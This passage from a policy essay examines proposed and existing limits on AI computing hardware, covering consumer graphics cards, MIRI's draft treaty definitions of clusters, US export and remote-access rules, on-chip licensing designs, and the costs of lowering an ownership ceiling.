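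The notice must include the card's TPP, its performance density, and a data sheet or other document showing whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centers or for consumers. Each notice can name only one end user, according to the bureau's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, so the government reviews one buyer at a time. The RTX 5090, with a TPP of 6,704, is subject to this process.

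The list of countries where the controls apply has changed repeatedly. A January 2025 rule required licenses worldwide for the most advanced chips, but that May the government announced it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The November 2026 rule restored the older country-based requirements and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for certain American-owned buyers.

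None of this limits how many cards an American may own at home. But in October 2026 Micro Center required buyers of an RTX 5090 to show identification, disclose where they would install the card and promise to keep it in the United States, which is close to a registration scheme (Morales, 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*). The paperwork follows federal guidance against smuggling, although the government does not seem to require the declaration, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). A regulator enforcing a ceiling would want much the same information and would also need to know about resales.

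### How useful are gaming cards for AI?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, studied whether China could get around the export controls by stockpiling gaming cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, simulates three scenarios through 2035:

- In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked.
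- With massive investment, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because the United States would respond, and used it as an upper bound.
- With improved enforcement, they have less legal access and have to smuggle some of the cards.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards in ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model as large as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to be. But it would provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so IAPS expected China to rely on gaming cards mainly if its domestic industry did badly.

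High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and give three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. At 2025 prices of about $2,500 for an RTX 5090 and $30,000 for an H100, the RTX 5090 gives about five times as much. IAPS estimated that data-center chips would be about three times as fast as gaming cards for training large models in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. Because they cost more than ten times as much, they would still do less training per dollar, at least before counting electricity, space and engineers.

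IAPS nevertheless advised the government to keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips for now. It is very hard to write a precise technical definition that chipmakers can't design around, and IAPS knew of no proposal that was good enough. It advised the government to look for one and, in the meantime, to refuse the exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI work.

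That is reasonable advice for export controls, where officials can examine a new product before approving its sale abroad, but it does not work well for a ceiling on ownership. If gaming cards did not count, one person could legally own 10,000 RTX 5090s, which together have the computing power of more than 4,200 H100s.

### Limits built into consumer products

A maker can also make consumer products less useful for AI. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to do this, because it would rather sell companies its expensive data-center chips. It dropped the direct link between gaming cards after the RTX 3090. The license for its driver, the software that operates the card, prohibits the use of gaming cards in data centers. IAPS suggests also voiding the warranty of cards that turn up in data centers in countries of concern.

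Such terms probably deter large, law-abiding companies, but they have less effect on a buyer who doesn't intend to ask NVIDIA for help. IAPS cites reports that Chinese workshops already rebuild gaming cards with more memory or in a shape that fits a server.

NVIDIA's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of a stronger limit. In February 2021, during a shortage of gaming cards, the company released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognized Ethereum mining and halved its speed. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA accidentally released a test version of its driver without the limiter. In May, it began putting an improved limiter on new cards. By August, programmers had got these cards to mine at about 70 percent of full speed, and in May 2022, about a year after the improved limiter was introduced, they restored full speed.

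Limiting a gaming card's use for AI would be harder than limiting its use for Ethereum mining, which was one fixed calculation that no game needed. Modern games use neural networks to sharpen their images, so the card has to be good at the same arithmetic as an AI model. A year's delay would also be less useful than it sounds, because people would still have the cards afterwards.

Game consoles are more restrictive, since they normally run only software that the manufacturer has approved. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest encouraging makers to lock most consumer AI chips in this way, perhaps through a small tax on chips that can run anything or that have fast networking. Most buyers would lose little. However, the PlayStation 3 once let owners install another operating system, and in 2010 the US Air Force used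 this feature to build a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of the consoles. Sony removed the feature that year, and within a year hackers had published a way around the console's security.

### Should consumer chips be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie propose putting a security processor beside each AI chip to block prohibited uses or let the owner prove what the chip was doing. They think consumer chips could probably do without one if governments make reasonable efforts to prevent stockpiling and to keep the chips from being useful in large numbers. Intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would probably notice a government or large company using gaming cards on a large scale, especially if it bought much of the world's supply. Restricting new cards would also do little about the millions that people already own.

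They admit that leading gaming cards are "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than data-center chips and are arguably better value. Their case depends on numbers and organization rather than a large technical gap. They accept that criminals could use gaming cards to run or modify models, but expect them to struggle to get powerful models' weights if the security processors protect those weights. That already looks doubtful for cyberattacks, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and about fifteen gaming cards have enough memory for it.

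How much gaming cards matter also depends on the policy's purpose. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the most powerful models of the day, and assume that better-equipped defenders can handle weaker ones. Gaming cards will probably never be the best way to train those most powerful models. But MIRI's ceiling has to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, and as algorithms improve, a collection of gaming cards could train a model that reaches that level, even if it is far weaker than the most powerful models of the day.

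For a ceiling, it is better to exempt hardware by quantity. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s have a lower combined TPP than sixteen H100s, so a household with one or two is exempt anyway. Someone with 10,000 is not an ordinary consumer, even if the cards are sold for gaming. Counting gaming cards also fits Aarne and Petrie's own aim of preventing stockpiling.

### When separate machines count as one

Scher and colleagues take this approach. Their draft sets no separate rule for consumer products and adds up the capacity of all the chips in a set, which avoids the weakness that GAO found in 2000, when buyers could link computers that were individually exempt. The harder question is which chips belong to the same set. The draft counts them together if any of these is true:

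- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
- their owners have networked them to work on something together.

The bandwidth figure is about 3 gigabytes per second, roughly 1/300 of an H100's direct links. Scher and colleagues chose it because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But the draft defines it as the sum of the bandwidth between machines, so twenty-six home computers with ordinary one-gigabit connections could exceed it. Read literally, the rule might treat all the gaming computers in a town with good internet service as a single cluster, which the drafters can't have meant. A limit on the connection between any two machines would avoid this, but it would also be looser.

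In April 2026 MIRI added a memory test. The definition in its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. MIRI made the change to close a gap that might have let someone evade the agreement with many small, unregistered sites.

The new test makes a large difference for some chips and almost none for others:

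| Chip | Most allowed by speed | Most allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 |
| H20 | 107 | 13 |
| RTX 5090 | 37 | 40 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 31 | 13 |
| RTX 5070 | 128 | 106 |

An owner has to satisfy both limits, so the number of H20s allowed without registration falls from 107 to 13. Kimi K3, which needs about 1,500 gigabytes for its weights, no longer fits in the memory of any unregistered cluster, but GLM-5.3, which needs about 407 gigabytes, still does.

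The wording leaves some doubt about whether the memory in gaming cards counts toward the memory limit. MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack, but the definition itself refers to accelerator memory, which seems to include their graphics memory. The same doubt applies to computers whose processor and graphics share one pool of memory. Three of Apple's 2025 Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes each would exceed the limit if the whole pool counts, although they are slow compared with even one H100.

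### Four places to try the definition

A gaming café with 120 computers, each with an RTX 5070, was below the ceiling under the original definition because it has only about 15 H100-equivalents of speed. But it also has 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it has probably been above the ceiling since April 2026. The cards are in one place, and it makes no difference that customers use them separately to play games. A university dormitory where 120 students own similar computers might be covered too, because the definition does not require the chips to have the same owner.

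The draft doesn't set a minimum size for a chip either, and its list of AI chips includes the small neural processors in phones. Apple rates the one in its iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 280. A stadium with 20,000 of these phones would contain about 350 H100-equivalents. An inspector would presumably ignore the stadium, but a criminal law should not rely on the inspector's discretion. Ignoring chips below a TPP of 1,600, the lowest score in the export rules, would exclude the phones and many cheap gaming cards, but the café's cards would still count.

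Whether a university's servers exceed the ceiling can depend on its network. Suppose the physics, biology and computer science departments each have one server with eight H100s, in separate buildings. No building has more than half the permitted amount. But if the campus network connects the servers at 100 gigabits per second, they count as one cluster of 24 H100s and exceed the ceiling. Slowing the network would not help if researchers used all three servers for the same job. To stay below the ceiling, the university would have to give up much of the benefit of sharing the servers or get rid of one. This result seems intended, since 24 linked H100s are equally capable of a prohibited training run whoever owns them.

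A weather supercomputer is covered because the draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples. After a 2023 upgrade, each of the American weather service's twin machines, Dogwood and Cactus, could perform about 14,500 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers. The TPP formula gives each a score of 928,000, or about 59 H100-equivalents. That overstates their value for AI, because they use general-purpose processors with no special hardware for short numbers. At 32 bits, the shortest length they handle well, each is about as fast as 29 H100s. That is still above the ceiling, but general-purpose processors would probably get much less AI training done than this figure suggests. The risk is low, but registering a few large, well-known government machines would also be little burden.

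The film studio has more reason to complain. If fourteen of its artists work in the same building with an RTX PRO 6000 each, their cards together have less than half the permitted speed but 1,344 gigabytes of graphics memory. The studio would have to register under the April 2026 definition, though it didn't under the November 2025 one. If it rendered on general-purpose processors instead, it would be less clear whether it had to register. The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, but adds that other hardware may count if someone can effectively repurpose it, and its notes would cover any chips above the threshold that could train or run AI. Almost any modern processor can run an AI model slowly, so the studio couldn't know whether it was breaking the law without a more precise definition.

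## What the rules require at each level, and how the levels are changed

If a film studio's hardware exceeds the ceiling, its obligations depend on how much control the law attaches to that amount of hardware. Governments have roughly six options, from leaving the owner alone to forbidding the activity, and one law can apply different options to different owners.

### From free ownership to prohibition

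Under free ownership, owners don't have to report anything or ask permission. MIRI's draft treaty allows free ownership of up to sixteen H100-equivalents, though owners still may not use the chips for banned training or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Free ownership costs nothing to administer, but officials can't tell someone with fifteen H100s from someone with none.

Sellers would have to keep the sales records. Scher and colleagues want governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They considered a formal register of all such chips and sales but rejected it because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for after governments have cataloged the clusters. Keeping records is cheap, but the records would miss small purchases. An RTX 5090 gaming card is 0.42 of an H100, so a sale of two is below the monitoring limit. Someone could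 buy two from each of nineteen shops and own 38 cards, just over the unlicensed ceiling, without any seller having to record a sale.

The draft's article on chip production seems stricter, because it calls for tracking every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility. Taken literally, this would leave no new AI chips for unregistered owners to buy, even though another article lets them own sixteen H100s' worth.

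Registration requires owners to tell the state what hardware they have. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to compile a register of all clusters above the ceiling, which they would then update at least every 90 days. It would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and the links between them. This is mostly paperwork, but officials can't check whether an entry is true without visiting the site.

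The United States briefly had such a rule for very large clusters. President Biden's executive order required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s, and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to hide something.

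A license requires the owner to ask permission first, and officials can refuse or set conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China works this way, and its conditions include laboratory tests and limits on quantity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump had announced that he would allow these sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government. A licensing office can attach conditions that have little to do with the danger that justified the license, such as this fee, which does not make anyone safer.

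When people rent chips, the cloud company can confirm who the customer is, who owns the customer's business and what the computing is for. Ansari describes a proposal in which the company also adds up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and gets a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. A customer can get around this by splitting the work among several cloud companies, unless the companies share their records.

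In a monitored facility, inspectors watch what the chips do. Scher and colleagues suggest using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to check that the owner described it truthfully. They would also let inspectors slow the links between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference does. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

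Software can already recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy in tests where nobody tried to fool the software. There is no good evidence of how well it would work if an owner disguised a training run as something else.

Constant monitoring is expensive for a small site. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent, since the American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. Unlike a power company, a firm with 24 H100s could not afford this, so the draft would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely.

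Each training run above 10^22 FLOP would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about a week, so a British university might have to wait for officials from two foreign governments to approve a week-long run.

The last option is prohibition. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Governments would punish violators at home. Against another country, the treaty allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centers. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization intends to build a superintelligence. Because enforcing the ban could lead to war, an accurate definition of a violation matters much more than it would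 in an ordinary licensing law.

### What American rules cover

American rules govern the export of AI chips and, since November 2026, some remote access to them, but they do not limit possession within the United States. A company in Texas can own 10,000 H100s without a federal license.

The broadest American scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, never took full effect. It introduced worldwide export licensing for advanced chips, with exceptions for buyers and countries that officials considered low-risk. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the framework's aim as regulating the spread of large clusters and the most advanced models.

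The framework would have let a customer in most countries receive chips with a combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s, without a license. This exemption would have spared universities and ordinary businesses from licensing, as an unlicensed ceiling is meant to. But the limit applied only to each year's deliveries, so a customer who ordered the maximum for three years would have owned about 5,100 H100s. The government formally rescinded the framework in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

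The rule that rescinded it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed a different gap. The bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a Chinese company could therefore rent chips in another country that an exporter would have needed a license to ship to China.

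Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 758 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Morrison Foerster adds that officials count data centers that work together as one, and that an owner who later begins providing this much access also needs a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

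At the speed MIRI assumes, 758 H100s would take about fifteen days to perform 10^24 operations, so a Chinese company could do a training run that MIRI would prohibit while staying within the American threshold. It could apparently also rent a similar number of chips from a second, unconnected data center. The threshold may still be reasonable, because the American rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, which takes far more hardware.

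### Aguirre's caps

*Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, proposes rules for chips at home as well as abroad, but it would leave much more hardware unregulated than MIRI would. Its reporting and permission requirements begin at about 1,000 H100s. Aguirre would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and running an AI system at more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

The limit on running speed has no equivalent in MIRI's draft. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it would still allow a very large system, with the computing power of 100,000 human brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. But it would restrict a dangerous model that already existed, which a limit on training cannot do.

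### Licenses inside the chips

Aguirre's plan relies on chips that stop working without permission. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a new license containing that number, and the chip checks the signature and resumes work. Because the number changes each time, the owner can't reuse an old license.

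Each circuit for this would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies spread across an H100 would use about half a percent of its 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable many copies instead of one, but all of them would be physically exposed. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. The guard processor would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip's communication.

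A cheaper approach would use the counters that H100s already have for finding faults. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against an owner who wants to cheat, because the chip's built-in software can access the counters and they were not designed to resist tampering.

None of these designs is ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give controls built into hardware their lowest readiness rating, which they reserve for methods without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common. That total of five and a half to eight years is longer than the 2.6 to 4.2 years it would take household computers to reach the ceiling of 32 H100s in the earlier example.

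A software update could add location tracking to existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining the update with security fixes so that more owners install it. An owner who objects to tracking might then refuse the security fixes too, which seems a bad tradeoff in a policy partly meant to prevent cyberattacks.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What stays free | What happens above that | Limits possession at home? | Status |
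|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents; some monitoring of sales above one | Declared and monitored facility | Yes | Proposal |
| Diffusion framework | Orders of about 1,700 H100s a year per customer | Export license, unless another exception applies | No | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | About 758 H100s of remote computing for Chinese companies | License, decided case by case | No | In force since November 19, 2026 |
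| Aguirre's caps | About 1,000 H100s | Reporting, with regular permission for linked clusters; prohibition at the caps | Yes | Proposal |
| Licenses inside chips | Whatever the authority allows | The chip stops unless the authority renews its license | They could | No working prototype |

MIRI's unlicensed allowance is far smaller than the others mainly because MIRI wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. The American rules are meant to keep rivals from catching up, and a few hundred chips would hardly help a rival do that.

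### Privacy

Under MIRI's draft, a company that wanted to train a moderate-sized model would have to show inspectors all its code and data, which could include medical records, bank details and trade secrets. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors could read the material on site, with the company logging their access, and could not take storage devices or data away. This would prevent most careless leaks, but an inspector could still remember a competitor's method and describe it back home.

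MIRI opposes extending the controls to household computers. Scher and colleagues write that "regardless of effectiveness, it is certainly not morally desirable to do so."

Four months earlier, Barnett and two colleagues, who all also helped draft the treaty, had been less firm. They hoped consumer computers would be exempt from monitoring unless sufficiently advanced models had spread or dangerous AI had come to need very little computing power. They also listed limits on consumer hardware sales, possibly with monitoring, among the measures a government might need, but rated this measure's readiness as low.

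The moral objection is clear, but governments may disregard it in an emergency. If a government believed that a gaming computer could produce something lethal, it would be under great pressure to search for gaming computers, whatever the treaty's drafters had thought. Anyone worried about this should want the ceiling to have an end date and officials to need new legislation before extending it to homes.

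### State power

Governments could use chip registers, data center inspections and interviews with researchers against critics or competitors. Chips that need license renewals to keep working would make this worse, because an official could shut down a newspaper's or an opposition party's computers by withholding renewal.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to liberty. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Their proposal would limit abuse by dividing control among several governments, defining each power narrowly and making its use visible. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including on its own citizens, and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

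The argument about ten people is serious for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives much less support to a government that wants a ceiling only to prevent cyberattacks. Existing surveillance shows that such controls are legally possible, but many people would see it as a reason not to add more. Dividing control between the United States and China is also an odd way to protect citizens of either country, since neither government has much reason to defend the other's dissidents.

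Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would bring a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development." They argue that acting early would be less intrusive in the end, because controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures. This is probably true of models that anyone can download, but the argument supports limits on training and release more directly than a limit on how many chips someone may own.

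### Research and small firms

A university department with three servers would have to declare them and probably move them to someone else's building, and it may find this harder than a large AI company, which can hire people to deal with inspectors. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, because many organizations already rent computers they never see, and the department would still own its chips. They suggest that governments offer subsidized electricity and other incentives.

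That is a fair answer for a group that only runs ordinary AI models, but less satisfactory for a laboratory that experiments on the hardware itself, or a hospital that keeps its servers on site so that patient data never leaves. A firm that bought its own machines to avoid paying a cloud company would also have to go back to renting. The draft allows gentler monitoring for sites that are sensitive for national security, but it doesn't mention hospitals.

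### Finding small clusters

Sixteen H100s at full power draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. That is too little to show up in satellite images or attract the power company's attention. Scher and colleagues expect the most useful tools for clusters of this size to be compulsory reporting, payments to owners, undercover operations and surveillance of the black market. The first two depend on the owner's cooperation. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for 6,250 clusters of sixteen.

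They reply that inspectors would start with the largest clusters, which contain most of the chips and could reach the training limits fastest. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, by the tenth day for those of more than 1,000, and by day 100 for those of more than 100. The rest would take two years. Whistleblowers would help expose secret projects, whose staff might fear superintelligence themselves.

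The order is sensible, but the two-year timetable doesn't match the treaty, which requires every cluster above the ceiling to be in a declared facility within 120 days. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a ceiling that began at sixteen H100s would need to be below two by the time inspectors had found the clusters of sixteen. Whistleblowers are unlikely to expose one person with two servers in a garage, so for small clusters the ceiling would mostly restrain people who were willing to obey it.

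### Who may move the ceiling

Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would be overseen by an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The technical body's head, the Director-General, could propose changes to the ceiling. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could make a change immediately, but it would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either government could veto that approval.

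The draft also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions. A government might therefore be able to cancel an emergency change before the thirty days end, though the text is unclear. Other countries could recommend amendments to the treaty, but the council would not have to adopt them.

Thirty days is fast for a treaty but gives owners very little time to comply. Governments would have to give fourteen days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, except in emergencies, so an owner newly above the ceiling would have about two weeks left to get the chips into a declared facility before the order might expire. Many owners would reasonably wait to see whether it expired.

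Scher and colleagues point out that requiring agreement protects the limits from short-term pressure to weaken them. But it also makes the limits equally hard to tighten. If one government vetoes an emergency reduction, the old, higher ceiling returns, even though the minimum compute needed for dangerous AI may have fallen. A rule that lowered the ceiling every year unless both governments voted to keep it would work better, because a deadlock would leave the stricter limit in force.

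The evidence for changing the levels would come mainly from tests of new models. The technical body could test any model whose developer had declared its training, to learn how much ability a given number of operations produces. It would also watch for new ways of getting better results from old models. But declared training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so these tests would reveal little about methods discovered in secret. The technical body would need informants, interviews or spies to learn about those.

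A conference of all member countries would review the agreement every three years. If efficiency tripled every year, the minimum would fall 27-fold between conferences, so the technical body would have to make most of the changes.

American agencies can act more quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its remote-access rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bureau used a procedure that let it skip the usual advance notice and public comment. The public can comment on the rule until January 2027. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

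An agency with such powers can loosen controls as quickly as it can tighten them. President Trump announced the sale of more powerful chips to China on December 8, 2025, and the new rule took effect 38 days later. Neither change required a prior estimate of what dangerous users could do with the chips.

The purpose of a limit also determines whether it should rise or fall over time. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold for training runs from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Raising the threshold makes sense for a law that singles out the leading models, because those models keep getting larger. But a hardware ceiling meant to prevent a fixed danger has to fall. A legislature that copied the European approach could end up raising the ceiling every few years, as American officials did with their supercomputer limit in the 1990s.

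### Why lowering is harder than raising

Raising the ceiling lets some owners stop filing reports and doesn't require the government to find anyone, but lowering it immediately puts some lawful owners in violation. If the ceiling fell from sixteen H100s to eight, a reduction that MIRI thinks may be necessary, someone who owns twelve, worth about $360,000 at 2025 prices, would need a declared facility. Splitting them between two buildings would not help, because the draft forbids dividing a cluster to escape the rules.

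Someone who owned twelve chips under the old ceiling never had to register them, so the government probably wouldn't know who the owner was. Each time the ceiling is lowered, officials must therefore start by finding people who were previously exempt from registration.

Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1991 treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. These are encouraging precedents for a deal between governments, but the governments owned the ships and warheads and knew where they were, which is not true of servers in private offices.

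The remote-access rule is a closer comparison. Data centers had provided computing power to Chinese companies for years, and two official opinions suggested that this was legal. Those already providing a significant amount when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue, or else "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The data center operators are large businesses with lawyers, and the bureau has leverage over them because they will want more American chips. An owner of twelve H100s who doesn't plan to buy more has less to lose by keeping quiet.

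### Machines already sold

A government could exempt people who bought their hardware before the change. This is fair to them and avoids most lawsuits, but an old chip benefits from new algorithms as much as a new one does. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, sixteen exempt H100s can do after two years what 144 could have done at the start. An exemption makes more sense if the owner must register and can sell only to a licensed buyer. Officials would then at least know where the machines were, and the exempt stock would shrink as chips wore out.

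The government could also buy the hardware. Scher and colleagues would let owners either sell their chips to the government or keep ownership while the chips sit in a monitored facility. Governments might also buy broken chips at a lower price to prevent anyone from repairing them for secret use. The US Constitution requires compensation if the government takes private property for public use.

A buy-back should be cheaper for chips than for most banned goods, because licensed data centers could still use them. The government could resell the chips it bought or help owners find a lawful buyer. Suppose 5,000 owners each had twelve H100s. Buying all 60,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.8 billion, and reselling them would recover part of it. However, the owners most likely to misuse their chips would also be the least likely to sell.

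If officials announced a schedule for lowering the ceiling, buyers would know what to expect before they spent their money. A ceiling that started at sixteen H100s and fell by two-thirds each year would be about 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. A laboratory could then rent a server instead of buying one that it would have to register within a year. But officials can't predict a sudden advance in algorithms when they set the schedule. If they had to change it, people who had relied on it would feel cheated, and some would have a good case for compensation.

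The gentlest remedy is to limit only new sales. Sellers could not supply an unlicensed customer beyond the new ceiling, but nobody would search for machines already in use. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the unlicensed stock would slowly shrink if sellers also recorded secondhand sales. This may be enough for a government that wants to make cyberattacks more expensive. It would be far too slow for MIRI's purpose if a new algorithm made existing small clusters dangerous.

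For most governments, a published schedule with an offer to buy would probably cause the least trouble. Either would work better if sellers had kept records from the beginning, including of sales well below the first ceiling. Officials could then write to the owner of twelve H100s instead of searching for them. But those records would also list people who had not needed a license, and MIRI's draft stops short of requiring such a list.
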